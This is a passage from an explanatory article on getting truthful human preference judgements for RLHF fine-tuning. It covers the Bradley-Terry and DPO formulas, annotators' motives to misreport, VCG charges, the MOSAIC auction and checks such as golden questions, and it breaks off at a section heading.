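# Getting truthful human preference judgements for fine-tuning when the same people are asked repeatedly

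## How preference judgements train a model, and who gains by misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements about its answers. The organisation that trains the model is the provider, and any person or group whose judgements are used in the training is an annotator. The provider shows an annotator two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It gathers many such judgements and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that annotators prefer.

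The provider sees only what an annotator reports, which may differ from what the annotator thinks. An annotator paid a fixed sum per judgement can save time by guessing, and one with strong views on how the model should answer can exaggerate them. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth, has dealt with similar problems in auctions and elections for decades. Researchers began to apply it to fine-tuning around 2024 and have so far produced mostly theory and simulations.

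### From pairs of answers to a trained model

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of March 2022. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the provider trains the language model to imitate those answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and the provider fits a separate reward model to their choices. Finally, the provider trains the language model further to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Providers rely on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

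Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

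Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The provider sets the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

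The basic model has one reward function for everybody. When annotators disagree, the fit settles on a compromise between them, without the provider having chosen how to combine their preferences. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this compromise amounts to a hidden rule for combining people's preferences, and that it can give annotators reason to report strategically.

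The last step needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and a language model that chases its scores without limit drifts towards answers that score well and read badly, such as repetitive or very long ones. Providers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

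Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their answer probabilities are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the exact solution, the best model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

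That solution shows how strongly reports can move a model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and the pooled reports put the preference for the first at 60%. The reward gap is then about 0.41, and the tuned model gives the first answer 2.25 times as often as the second if $\tau = 0.5$, or about 58 times as often if $\tau = 0.1$. If the pooled preference for the first answer is 40% instead, the same ratios favour the second.

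Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target without a reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards, writing the reward in terms of the probabilities of the tuned and starting models:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The resulting formula for the annotator's choice contains only the language model's own probabilities, so the provider can fit the language model to the choices directly. DPO is simpler to run, but it does nothing about disagreement or dishonesty. Rawat notes that it does no more than a reward model to settle whose preferences count.

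### Collecting judgements once or in rounds

In the one-shot or offline setting, the provider collects all judgements, trains the model and stops. Most of the theory of payments for honest feedback assumes this setting. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes the alternative, which is to work in rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, annotators report how strongly they prefer one answer to the other, and the provider combines the reports and updates the model with DPO. Hao and Duan add a step in which the provider revises how much weight each annotator's reports will carry in the next round.

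The main argument for collecting preference data in rounds is that old data becomes less useful as the model changes. Models write differently, so judgements of one model's answers are a poorer guide to another's. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says an important assumption in the field is that the best data comes from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta's Llama models are the best-known examples of this repeated collection. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2 in 2023, and Llama 3 went through six rounds in 2024, with the best models from each round used in the next.

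Hao and Duan based their weekly rounds on that period. Training has since changed a good deal, but Lambert, in a text that runs to 2026, still describes vendors who deliver in weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. Teams expect to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

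The larger change is in what human judgements are for. Since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, many developers have built their training around tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and have kept preference judgements for qualities that no program can check. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places RLHF after the checkable tasks, as a separate stage for instruction-following and the quality of conversation. AI judges have also taken over part of the work that remains:

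- Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, trains a reward model only on human judgements, which it buys from several vendors. It combines those scores with AI judges, which it can redirect without waiting for new human data. In one audit the reward model gave a middling score or better to 87.8% of the answers that broke safety policy, so an AI safety judge has the power to overrule it.
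- Nvidia, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), trains an AI judge on two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data, and the judge then scores the model's answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, keeps this arrangement and adds newly collected preference data.
- DeepSeek goes furthest. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it drops the conventional reward model, has the language model grade answers against written rubrics, and reports that a minimal set of human annotations is enough.

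Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, at least outside the companies. The practice in these reports probably makes the honesty of each human judgement matter more, even as it reduces the number of judgements. When a small set of human reports trains the judge that scores everything else, a false report in that set can affect many scores. People are also left mostly with judgements for which the provider has no right answer to check them against.

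### Four reasons to report falsely

The most common motive for misreporting is to save effort, with no wish to mislead anyone. An annotator paid a flat rate per judgement earns the same for reading two long answers, which takes minutes, as for picking one at random, which takes a second. The provider can address this by making pay depend on the report. It can mix in questions with known answers and apply a proper scoring rule, which scores stated probabilities so that annotators do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. When no right answer exists, it can use peer prediction, which compares annotators' reports with one another.

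Once pay depends on reports, an annotator can also try to earn more by reporting whatever pays best. For example, a bonus for agreeing with colleagues rewards annotators for correctly guessing the popular answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who falsely claim experience or devices to get into better-paid tasks. Scoring rules and peer prediction also address this motive, but only if the provider designs the payment so that the honest report earns the most.

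Other annotators want to steer the model, perhaps towards a political view or a writing style, and may not care about the pay at all. The provider can charge each of them a VCG payment equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. It can also avoid payments and combine the reports by a rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. The standard example is the median, which doesn't change when an already extreme report moves further out.

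The fourth motive exists only when collection is repeated. If the provider gives more weight to annotators who did well in earlier rounds, each report also affects the annotator's influence in later rounds. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, this is the annotators' only motive, and they want the largest total weight over all rounds. Hao and Duan liken it to the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over the final forecast. They propose cutting an annotator's weight in proportion to the squared error of each report, measured against what turns out to be true, so that annotators keep the most weight on average by reporting the probability they believe.

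A remedy for one motive can be useless against another. VCG payments assume that annotators care how the model turns out, so they give a bored annotator no reason to read the answers. A small bonus for accuracy will do little to change the reports of an annotator whose business depends on what the model recommends. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that work on these mechanisms typically assumes contracted professionals, whereas chat services also collect preferences from ordinary users. Those users usually receive no pay that a provider could adjust, and the paper proposes filtering and weighting their judgements by quality instead.

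### Two annotators and an average

Even in the simplest case, people have a motive to steer the model by misreporting. Suppose Anna and Ben each report, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely it is that answer A is better than answer B, and the provider trains on the average. Anna believes the probability is 0.6, and Ben reports 0.2. If Anna reports honestly, the average is 0.4 and the model will lean towards B. If she reports 1.0 instead, the average is 0.6, which is the result she wants.

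Ben can make the same calculation. If his honest view is 0.2 and he expects Anna to report 1, his best report is 0, which brings the average to 0.5. Anna would now like to report 1.2, but the scale stops at 1, so neither can improve further. They would end up at the same two extremes for any pair of beliefs on opposite sides of 0.5. The provider therefore sees an average of 0.5 in every such case and learns nothing about how strongly either of them feels. Hao and Duan describe the same behaviour among users who choose 0 or 10 on a 0-to-10 scale to pull the overall rating towards their own opinion.

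The example is fairly realistic. Hao and Duan describe plain averaging as the current practice in fine-tuning, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many votes on a single pair also reproduces the average vote. Annotators who can only pick A or B have less room to exaggerate than those who grade their preference on a scale. Lambert notes that some providers collect graded answers and reduce them to a binary choice before training.

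### What a guarantee can promise

A *mechanism* is the rule, announced in advance, that turns reports into a trained model and into payments or weights for the annotators. Averaging the reports and paying annotators a flat rate is a mechanism, though a poor one.

A mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is at least as good for each annotator as any other report, whatever the others report. Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Averaging is not truthful, as Anna's case shows. A mechanism is *truthful in equilibrium* if honesty is best for each annotator if the others are honest too. This condition is much weaker, because it guarantees nothing once annotators expect each other to lie.

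A mechanism is *approximately truthful* if an annotator can gain no more than a stated small amount by misreporting. With 100 annotators, one report can move the average by at most 0.01, so averaging is approximately truthful for people who care only about how close the result is to their own view. This bound on one annotator's gain does not limit the damage to the provider when all 100 exaggerate in the same direction.

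*Individual rationality* means that an honest annotator never ends up worse off than by staying out. This matters most for mechanisms that charge annotators, since they can leave. *Social welfare* is the sum or average of the annotators' true valuations of the trained model. Suppose Anna and Ben each lose the squared distance between the result and their own belief. Their losses total 0.08 under honest averaging and 0.10 when both exaggerate, because Ben loses more from the exaggeration than Anna gains.

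*Regret* measures the provider's side. It is the provider's accumulated loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, which for Hao and Duan means relying on the single most accurate annotator throughout. With one pair of answers per round, it is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{p}_t - p_t)^2 \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_{i,t} - p_t)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the combined report in round $t$, $p_{i,t}$ is what annotator $i$ believes, and $p_t$ is 1 or 0 according to which answer proved better. Hao and Duan prove that under averaging regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Honesty alone does not cure this, because a careless annotator keeps the same say for ever. Their own mechanism holds the growth to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It shrinks slowly, however: cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times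 as many rounds, and a six-week contract with weekly batches has six.

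## Charging annotators for their influence on the model

Anna exaggerated because she paid nothing for doing so. Suppose the provider still trains on the average report but charges her for whatever Ben loses because she takes part. Without her, the result would be Ben's own 0.2 and he would lose nothing. If she reports honestly, the average is 0.4 and Ben's squared-distance loss is 0.04. Anna pays that amount on top of her own loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.08. If she exaggerates to get her 0.6, she loses nothing herself but pays 0.16 for Ben's loss, so she does better by being honest.

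This charge is a VCG payment, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, the economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. It is harder to apply when the result is a language model instead of a single number, because the provider must work out how the model would have turned out without each annotator's judgements.

### One model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, worked out the payment for a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Each annotator in it is a group, such as a hospital or a department of a company, and the $w_i$ members of group $i$ all have the same tastes. The group reports its size and a reward model. A member's valuation of a language model, $v_i(\theta)$, is the average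 reward of the answers that the model gives. The provider then looks for the model $\theta$ that does best on

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta) \;-\; D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\theta_0$. The KL penalty of ordinary RLHF is one example. Rewards cannot be negative, and each group must scale its reward model so that either its best answer scores 1 or the scores of all answers add up to 1. What a group gains in the end is its total valuation, $w_i v_i(\theta)$, minus what it pays.

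If the provider charges nothing, a group can gain by understating how much it values the answer it likes least. Take two groups with one member each. Group 1 values a cautious answer at 1 and a friendly one at 0.5, and group 2 has the opposite preferences. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and fine-tuning uses a KL penalty with strength $\tau = 0.5$. When both groups are honest, the two answers have the same total reward, so the model doesn't change and each group's average valuation is 0.75. If group 1 instead reports that it values the friendly answer at 0, the cautious answer's total reward is 0.5 higher than the friendly one's, and the model gives the cautious answer 73% of the time. Group 1's true average valuation rises to 0.87, and group 2's falls to 0.63.

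Sun and colleagues prove that a group benefits from scoring its worst answer lower than it truly values it, whatever the other groups report. They assume that the group prefers some answers to others and places at least a little value on the worst one, and that the trained model never rules out any answer completely. The lie makes the model less likely to give the group's worst answer and more likely to give answers the group prefers. If the scores have to add up to 1, the group moves the points it took away to its favourite.

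A group that already scores its worst answer at 0 cannot lower that score, but it can usually gain by changing a score in the middle. Under the KL penalty, and with the best answer fixed at 1, the condition in the proof implies that the group gains by overstating its score for any middling answer it likes better than the model's average output, and understating its score for any it likes less. Honest scoring is therefore safe in few cases. For example, a group that scores every answer either 0 or 1 has no middling scores to change, though it can still overstate its size.

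### Why the charge makes honesty the best report

To work out group $i$'s charge, the provider needs the welfare of everyone else. Write $W_{-i}(\theta)$ for the objective above with group $i$'s valuation left out and the penalty kept in. If $\theta^*$ is the model that the provider chooses using all the reports, group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\theta} W_{-i}(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

This is the others' welfare under the model that would be best without group $i$, minus their welfare under the model they actually get. Subtracting the charge from the group's valuation gives

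$$w_i v_i(\theta^*) - p_i = \big[\,w_i v_i(\theta^*) + W_{-i}(\theta^*)\,\big] - \max_{\theta} W_{-i}(\theta)$$

Group $i$ cannot change the last term, because the provider calculates it without that group's report. The bracket is the provider's own objective with group $i$'s true tastes in it. The group therefore wants the provider to maximise that objective, and the provider will do so if the group reports its true tastes. This holds even if the other groups lie, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and not merely an equilibrium.

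With the cautious and friendly answers, group 1 pays 0.06 and keeps 0.69 if it is honest. If it lies, its valuation rises by 0.12, but its charge rises from 0.06 to 0.23, so it keeps only 0.63.

A choice between two finished models, with no penalty term, shows the same thing in whole numbers:

| | Value of model A | Value of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 |

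If all three groups are honest, A wins by 5 to 4. Without group 1, the provider would have chosen B, which is worth a total of 4 to groups 2 and 3. They get nothing from A, so group 1 pays 4 and has a net gain of 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won even if either one had been absent.

Now suppose group 2 claims that B is worth 6 to it. B wins by 7 to 5. Without group 2, the others would have had A, which is worth 5 to them, but now they have B, which is worth 1. Group 2 pays the difference of 4 for a model that is worth 3 to it, so it would have done better to be honest and pay nothing. Group 1 cannot gain by lying either. If it claims that A is worth only 4.5, it still pays 4, because that amount is set by the other groups' reports. If it claims less than 4, B wins and group 1 loses its gain of 1.

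The mechanism is also individually rational. An honest group gains at least as much by taking part as it would from the model trained without it, so it is at least as well off taking part as staying out, even if outsiders can use the model for free. Because no reward is negative, the group's final gain is never below zero.

### How much freedom the provider has in setting charges

The provider could add a subscription fee to the charge, or pay each group a fixed amount and deduct the charge from it. Neither affects the incentive to be honest, because neither depends on what the group reports. Sun and colleagues show that any two truthful payment rules for the same training rule differ only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect, so no other kind of change would keep the payment rule truthful. Their result covers penalties, including the KL penalty, under which similar reports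 lead to similar models.

If the provider never wants to pay a group, it must charge at least the VCG amount. If it also never wants to charge an honest group more than the model is worth to that group, it can sometimes add almost nothing to the VCG amount. This happens, for example, when the starting model hardly ever gives the group's favourite answer and all the other groups oppose that answer. The group then gets almost no value from the trained model, so even a small fee would exceed that value.

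This is awkward for a provider that hopes to recover the cost of training, because VCG charges depend on how much the groups disagree, not on the cost of computing. If all three groups in the table had preferred A, none of them would have paid anything.

Errors in the rewards weaken the guarantee slightly. The provider may, for example, estimate valuations from a sample of answers. If the reward it uses for each answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the one the group reported, group $i$ can gain at most $2 w_i \varepsilon$ by misreporting its tastes. For a group of 100 people and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 2, while the model could be worth up to 100 to the group. The mechanism is then approximately truthful, and a group will probably be honest if working out a good lie takes more effort than a gain of 2 is worth. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) has a similar bound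 for an advertising auction, where the possible gain is proportional to twice the combined error of the platform's estimates.

The condition on $\varepsilon$ is stricter than it looks because it has to hold for every possible answer, including answers unlike those the reward model was fitted on.

### The extra training runs

To charge ten groups, the provider must train ten extra models, each without one of the groups, only to calculate the payments. It therefore needs eleven training runs instead of one. VCG payments have this problem in general. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026), which is about distributed optimisation, also counts $N+1$ problems to solve for $N$ participants. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

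- **Saved versions.** Providers normally save intermediate versions of a model while they train it. The provider can take whichever of these is best for the other groups and use it in place of the model trained without group $i$. This needs no extra training, and the charge is never negative. But group $i$'s report has influenced every saved version, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be best. The paper's defence is that the influence is too complicated for a group to exploit in practice.
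- **Stopping early.** The provider can train a model without group $i$ but stop before it is finished. Group $i$'s report plays no part in that model, so honesty remains the best policy. However, the unfinished model may serve the other groups worse than the final one does. The charge then comes out negative, and the provider has to pay the group.

Each shortcut gives something up because a rule that is truthful, never leaves an honest group with negative utility and never pays a group must come very close to the VCG charge in some situations. It is still an open question whether such a rule could be computed quickly.

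### Tests on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on the small Llama-2 7B model. In one task the model acted as an assistant, and one group valued harmlessness while the other valued humour. In the other task it summarised Reddit posts, and one group valued the quality of the summary while the other valued its faithfulness to the post. The groups had 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3 members. To save computation, the researchers trained one model for each reward, blended the models' parameters in various proportions, and let the provider choose the best blend.

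They tested two ways a group could lie. It could report its size multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, which takes no knowledge of the other group, or it could report $\beta$ times its own reward model plus $(1-\beta)$ times the other group's. With $\beta$ above 1, the second lie marks down whatever the other group likes. Both lies raised the group's valuation of the resulting model. Once the group had to pay, it had the highest net gain in every setting when it reported honestly.

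An additional test with three groups gives a better idea of the amounts. Four people valued helpfulness, five valued harmlessness and three valued humour. The helpfulness group multiplied its size by various factors while the others were honest:

| Reported size, as a multiple of the true size | Group's valuation | Charge | Net gain | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
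| 1 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without a charge, the group would have claimed to be three times its size, almost quadrupling its valuation at everyone else's expense. With the charge, it would have paid far more than it gained from that claim. Overstating its size by half made no difference, because the provider chose the same blend. This is consistent with truthfulness, which requires only that no lie does better than honesty.

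A group also loses very little by lying slightly. In a simulation with five groups and ten possible answers, one group moved a little reported reward from its least-liked answer to its favourite. Doubling this distortion from 0.001 to 0.002 roughly doubled what the group gained from the model and roughly quadrupled its net loss after the charge. At the smaller distortion, the net loss was about a hundredth of the gain. So the charge strongly discourages large exaggerations but gives a group hardly any reason to be exact. That may be enough for training, since small distortions do little harm.

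The groups in these tests were reward models, and nobody paid real money. The provider also picked exactly the best model from a fixed list, a case where the proof already guarantees the result. The tests are mainly useful for showing how much a group could gain by lying if nobody charged it.

### Auctioning one reply at a time

In practice, fine-tuning stops at a model that is good enough rather than the best one, which leaves a gap in the VCG argument. If a group reports its true tastes, the provider will aim at them, but a different report might happen to lead the training to a model the group likes better. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG payments for this reason. Their application, in which advertisers bid to influence a chatbot's replies, would also require fine-tuning a model for every query,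 which they consider far too expensive.

Their mechanism, MOSAIC, leaves the model as it is and works on one reply at a time:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies to the user's question. Its instructions include a short description of each advertiser.
2. Each advertiser reports how much every candidate is worth to it, and the platform adds up the values.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chances are better if its total value is high and if the ordinary model would have been likely to write it.
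4. The advertisers pay according to a formula that goes back to the economist Jean-Charles Rochet in 1987.

As the number of candidates grows, the replies approach those of a model perfectly fine-tuned for the advertisers' total reward, with the usual KL penalty. Advertisers do best by being honest, however few candidates there are. In tests with Llama-2 7B on 50 queries, with two invented advertisers per query, about 20 candidates came close to the perfectly fine-tuned model, using roughly as much computation as five ordinary replies.

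This is closely related to VCG, although Soumalias and colleagues present it as an alternative. With their adjustment to Rochet's formula, an advertiser's expected gain is the best value of the objective with that advertiser minus the best value without it. The same expression gives each group's gain in Sun and colleagues' work. MOSAIC avoids the problem of inexact training because it optimises only over a short list of candidates, for which the platform can calculate the best probabilities exactly. A provider that fine-tunes could similarly choose from a list of models that it fixed before seeing any reports, much as in the Llama-2 tests.

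The advertising case also shows why it matters to assume that rewards are never negative. An advertiser may dislike a reply, for example because it recommends a competitor, and the user sees the same reply whether or not that advertiser took part. Soumalias and colleagues can therefore guarantee a gain of at least zero only to honest advertisers who dislike none of the candidate replies, though advertisers gained on average in their tests. Their formula also implies that an advertiser can expect to do at least as well as if the platform had drawn from the same candidates and ignored that advertiser's values.

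### Charging for a pooled judgement

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, stay closer to how providers collect judgements today. Their annotators report probabilities, as Anna and Ben do, and the provider combines the reports on each question before training. In their example, the provider takes the lowest probability that anyone reports for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. One annotator's true probability for the first answer is 0.6, and everyone else's is 0.2. If they all report honestly, the pooled probability for that answer is one third. The first annotator can raise it to exactly 0.6 by reporting 13/15 instead, no matter how many others there are.

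To prevent this, the provider chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports. It then charges each annotator for how much their report increases the total distance between the pooled opinion and the other annotators' reports. Anna's charge at the start of this section is an example that uses squared distance. Other measures of distance lead to other ways of pooling. For example, the KL divergence gives a geometric mean.

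This charge takes much less computation than one based on retrained models, because the provider only has to solve a small problem about a few probabilities, once for all annotators and once with each annotator left out. The weakness is that Park and colleagues assume annotators care only about how close the pooled opinion on each question comes to their own. An annotator who wants the model to recommend a certain product everywhere might accept the charge on one question in order to influence thousands of the model's other answers. The paper's experiments, on summarising Reddit posts, do not test the charge.

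### Who would pay

One objection is that annotators expect to be paid, and few would agree to pay for their influence on the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most providers impose no such charge. They suggest that a government agency regulating a shared model could collect it as a tax, or that a company could adjust what it pays its annotators. The second idea is workable in principle, since a provider can deduct the charge from a fixed wage without changing anyone's incentives.

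Sun and colleagues' charge would still be a poor fit for ordinary annotation work. With a thousand annotators, calculating it would take a thousand extra training runs, and most of the resulting deductions would be tiny. Bored annotators could avoid every deduction by reporting that they like all answers equally.

Sun and colleagues consider a different case, in which groups such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company share a model because separate ones would cost too much. The groups agree on most things but have different specialities, and they have to divide the training bill. Because they are few and have budgets, the invoices and the extra training runs become manageable. However, they would have to trust the provider's arithmetic, because each invoice depends on a model that nobody will ever use and on reports that the other groups may want to keep private.

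The hospitals would also have to put a money value on their preferences. The theory adds rewards and payments as if they were in the same unit, and the scaling of the reward models fixes how strongly any one person's preferences can count. This stops a rich hospital from outbidding a poor one, but it also hides real differences in what is at stake. If the model matters twice as much to one hospital's staff as the scaling allows, that hospital does best to report twice its true size. Comparisons between pairs of answers also don't show how much money a preference is worth. The paper leaves for future work the case in which groups supply only such comparisons, as they would for DPO. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals with the related case in which the organiser has to learn the preferences along the way.

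The hospitals might want a fairer objective than the largest total valuation. A max-min rule would choose the model that is best for the worst-off group, and Nash welfare would maximise the product of the groups' valuations. The VCG charge works for neither. It makes a group honest by adding the others' welfare to its own valuation, which reproduces the provider's objective only if that objective is a sum. A truthful charge may still exist for other rules. Rochet found the exact condition for this, but it involves every possible chain of false reports and is hard to check. If the groups refuse to pay, the provider has to use rules without payments, such as the median.

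The most serious gap is collusion, since the proof considers only one group lying at a time. Suppose groups 2 and 3 in the table agree that each will claim B is worth 6. B now wins by 12 to 5. It would still win with only one of them, so they get their preferred model and neither pays anything. Group 1 loses the 5 that A was worth to it, and the provider collects nothing. Group 2 could do this alone by registering as two separate groups. A provider that deals with a handful of hospitals can check that each one exists. It can do much less about an agreement between them, and organisations that share a city and a model have plenty of chances to make one.

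## Paying annotators by checking answers or comparing them with others'

Hospitals that share a model care how it turns out, so charging them for influence over it can change what they report. Most paid annotators will never use the model they help to train, so the provider has to pay them more for careful, honest work than for guessing.

### Checking a sample of answers

Suppose comparing two answers properly takes effort that an annotator values at five cents. An expert checks some of the judgements, and the provider deducts a penalty for every mistake the expert finds. Careful annotators get 90% right and guessers get 50%. If the expert checks one judgement in ten, guessing raises the chance of a penalty by four percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $1.25 to make careful comparison worthwhile. If the expert checks one in a hundred, the penalty must be at least $12.50.

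Checking fewer judgements saves the expert's time but exposes annotators to more risk. A careful annotator loses an average of 1.25 cents per judgement to honest mistakes at either rate, but at the lower rate the loss comes as an occasional deduction of $12.50, which many people would refuse to risk for work that pays cents.

Frangias, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking*, designed a contract that withholds the whole payment instead. The provider wants to rank a set of items and asks annotators to compare them in pairs. An annotator who makes an effort has a probability $\pi$ of being reliable, which means getting every comparison right. All other annotators answer according to a random ranking. The provider verifies a few comparisons without revealing which, and pays a fixed sum to each annotator who got all of those right.

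A random ranking gets each verified comparison right half the time, so checking $v$ comparisons catches an unreliable annotator with probability $1 - 2^{-v}$. This holds only if the verified pairs have no items in common. Someone who has guessed A over B and B over C will put A over C to be consistent, so checking that third pair would add nothing.

Making an effort raises an annotator's chance of getting paid by $\pi(1-2^{-v})$. If the effort costs $C$ in total, the payment therefore has to be at least

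$$p = \frac{C}{\pi\,(1-2^{-v})}$$

For example, 100 comparisons might cost an annotator $10 of effort, with $\pi = 0.8$:

| Verified comparisons | Chance of exposing an unreliable annotator | Smallest payment | Annotator's average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| 2 | 75% | $16.67 | $4.17 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $14.29 | $1.79 |
| 5 | 96.9% | $12.90 | $0.40 |
| 10 | 99.9% | $12.51 | $0.01 |

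The first few checks save the provider a lot of money, but checks beyond about the fifth save little more. The payment never falls below $12.50, because one annotator in five fails despite trying.

The provider can use the same verified comparisons for everybody, so the number it needs grows very slowly with the number of annotators. By the paper's formula, 12 verified comparisons give a 99.5% chance of exposing every unreliable annotator among 100, and 19 are enough for 10,000. Frangias and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 annotators and 100 items in which the annotators' costs or reliability differed from what the provider assumed. The provider still recovered nearly all the comparisons if it paid enough.

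Using the same checks for everyone makes the contract vulnerable to annotators who share information with each other, and the paper assumes that they don't. It also assumes that there is a correct ranking to check answers against.

### When there is no correct answer to check

Careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, a careful annotator will agree with an expert only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a guesser will agree with the expert 50% of the time. If the expert checks one judgement in ten, the penalty for disagreeing would have to be $25 to make it worthwhile for an annotator to spend five cents' worth of effort on each judgement.

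*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many judgements an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four public preference datasets, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 judgements per annotator. The fourth needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. An annotator might produce 1,000 judgements a week, so a provider that could afford to have experts inspect that many might as well have them do the annotation.

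One proposal is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. If a careful annotator repeats the earlier choice 95% of the time and a guesser 50%, a fairly small number of repeats is enough to distinguish them. Annotators with unusual tastes also pass, as they should. But the method assumes that careless annotators choose at random, and one who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

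The older approach is to hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have a clear answer and look like the others. They find candidates by taking the pairs an existing reward model is most certain about. For the most certain tenth of pairs, the model agreed with the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

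They tested this with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. Some golden questions were real pairs, and others were instructions such as "Please select the first option", which surveys often use to catch inattentive people. Annotators who passed the check did better on the remaining questions than those who failed, and the difference was larger when the check used real pairs. Real pairs are therefore better for finding careless annotators, though the comparison doesn't show whether a bonus makes anyone more careful. An annotator who skims can also get the obvious pairs right and guess on the close ones, where the provider most needs a human opinion.

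*Users as Annotators* proposes a similar check for the unpaid users of a chat service. The service shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's answers.

### Bonuses with and without a pass mark

Once the provider can measure quality, it has to decide how pay should depend on quality. A common scheme is a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test. But an annotator who is comfortably above the pass mark can make less effort and still be almost certain to pass. More test questions make the measurement more precise, but they also let annotators aim closer to the pass mark.

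*How Humans Help LLMs* compares this pass-mark scheme with a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality, judging both against an ideal case in which the provider can see exactly how careful each annotator is. With $n$ test questions, the provider's shortfall from that ideal shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the pass mark and like $1/n$ under the steady bonus. Going from 100 to 400 questions would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the pass mark and to 25% with the steady bonus. No other contract makes the shortfall shrink faster than the steady bonus does. These results assume that annotators dislike risk and can adjust their effort by any small amount.

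### Paying for stated probabilities

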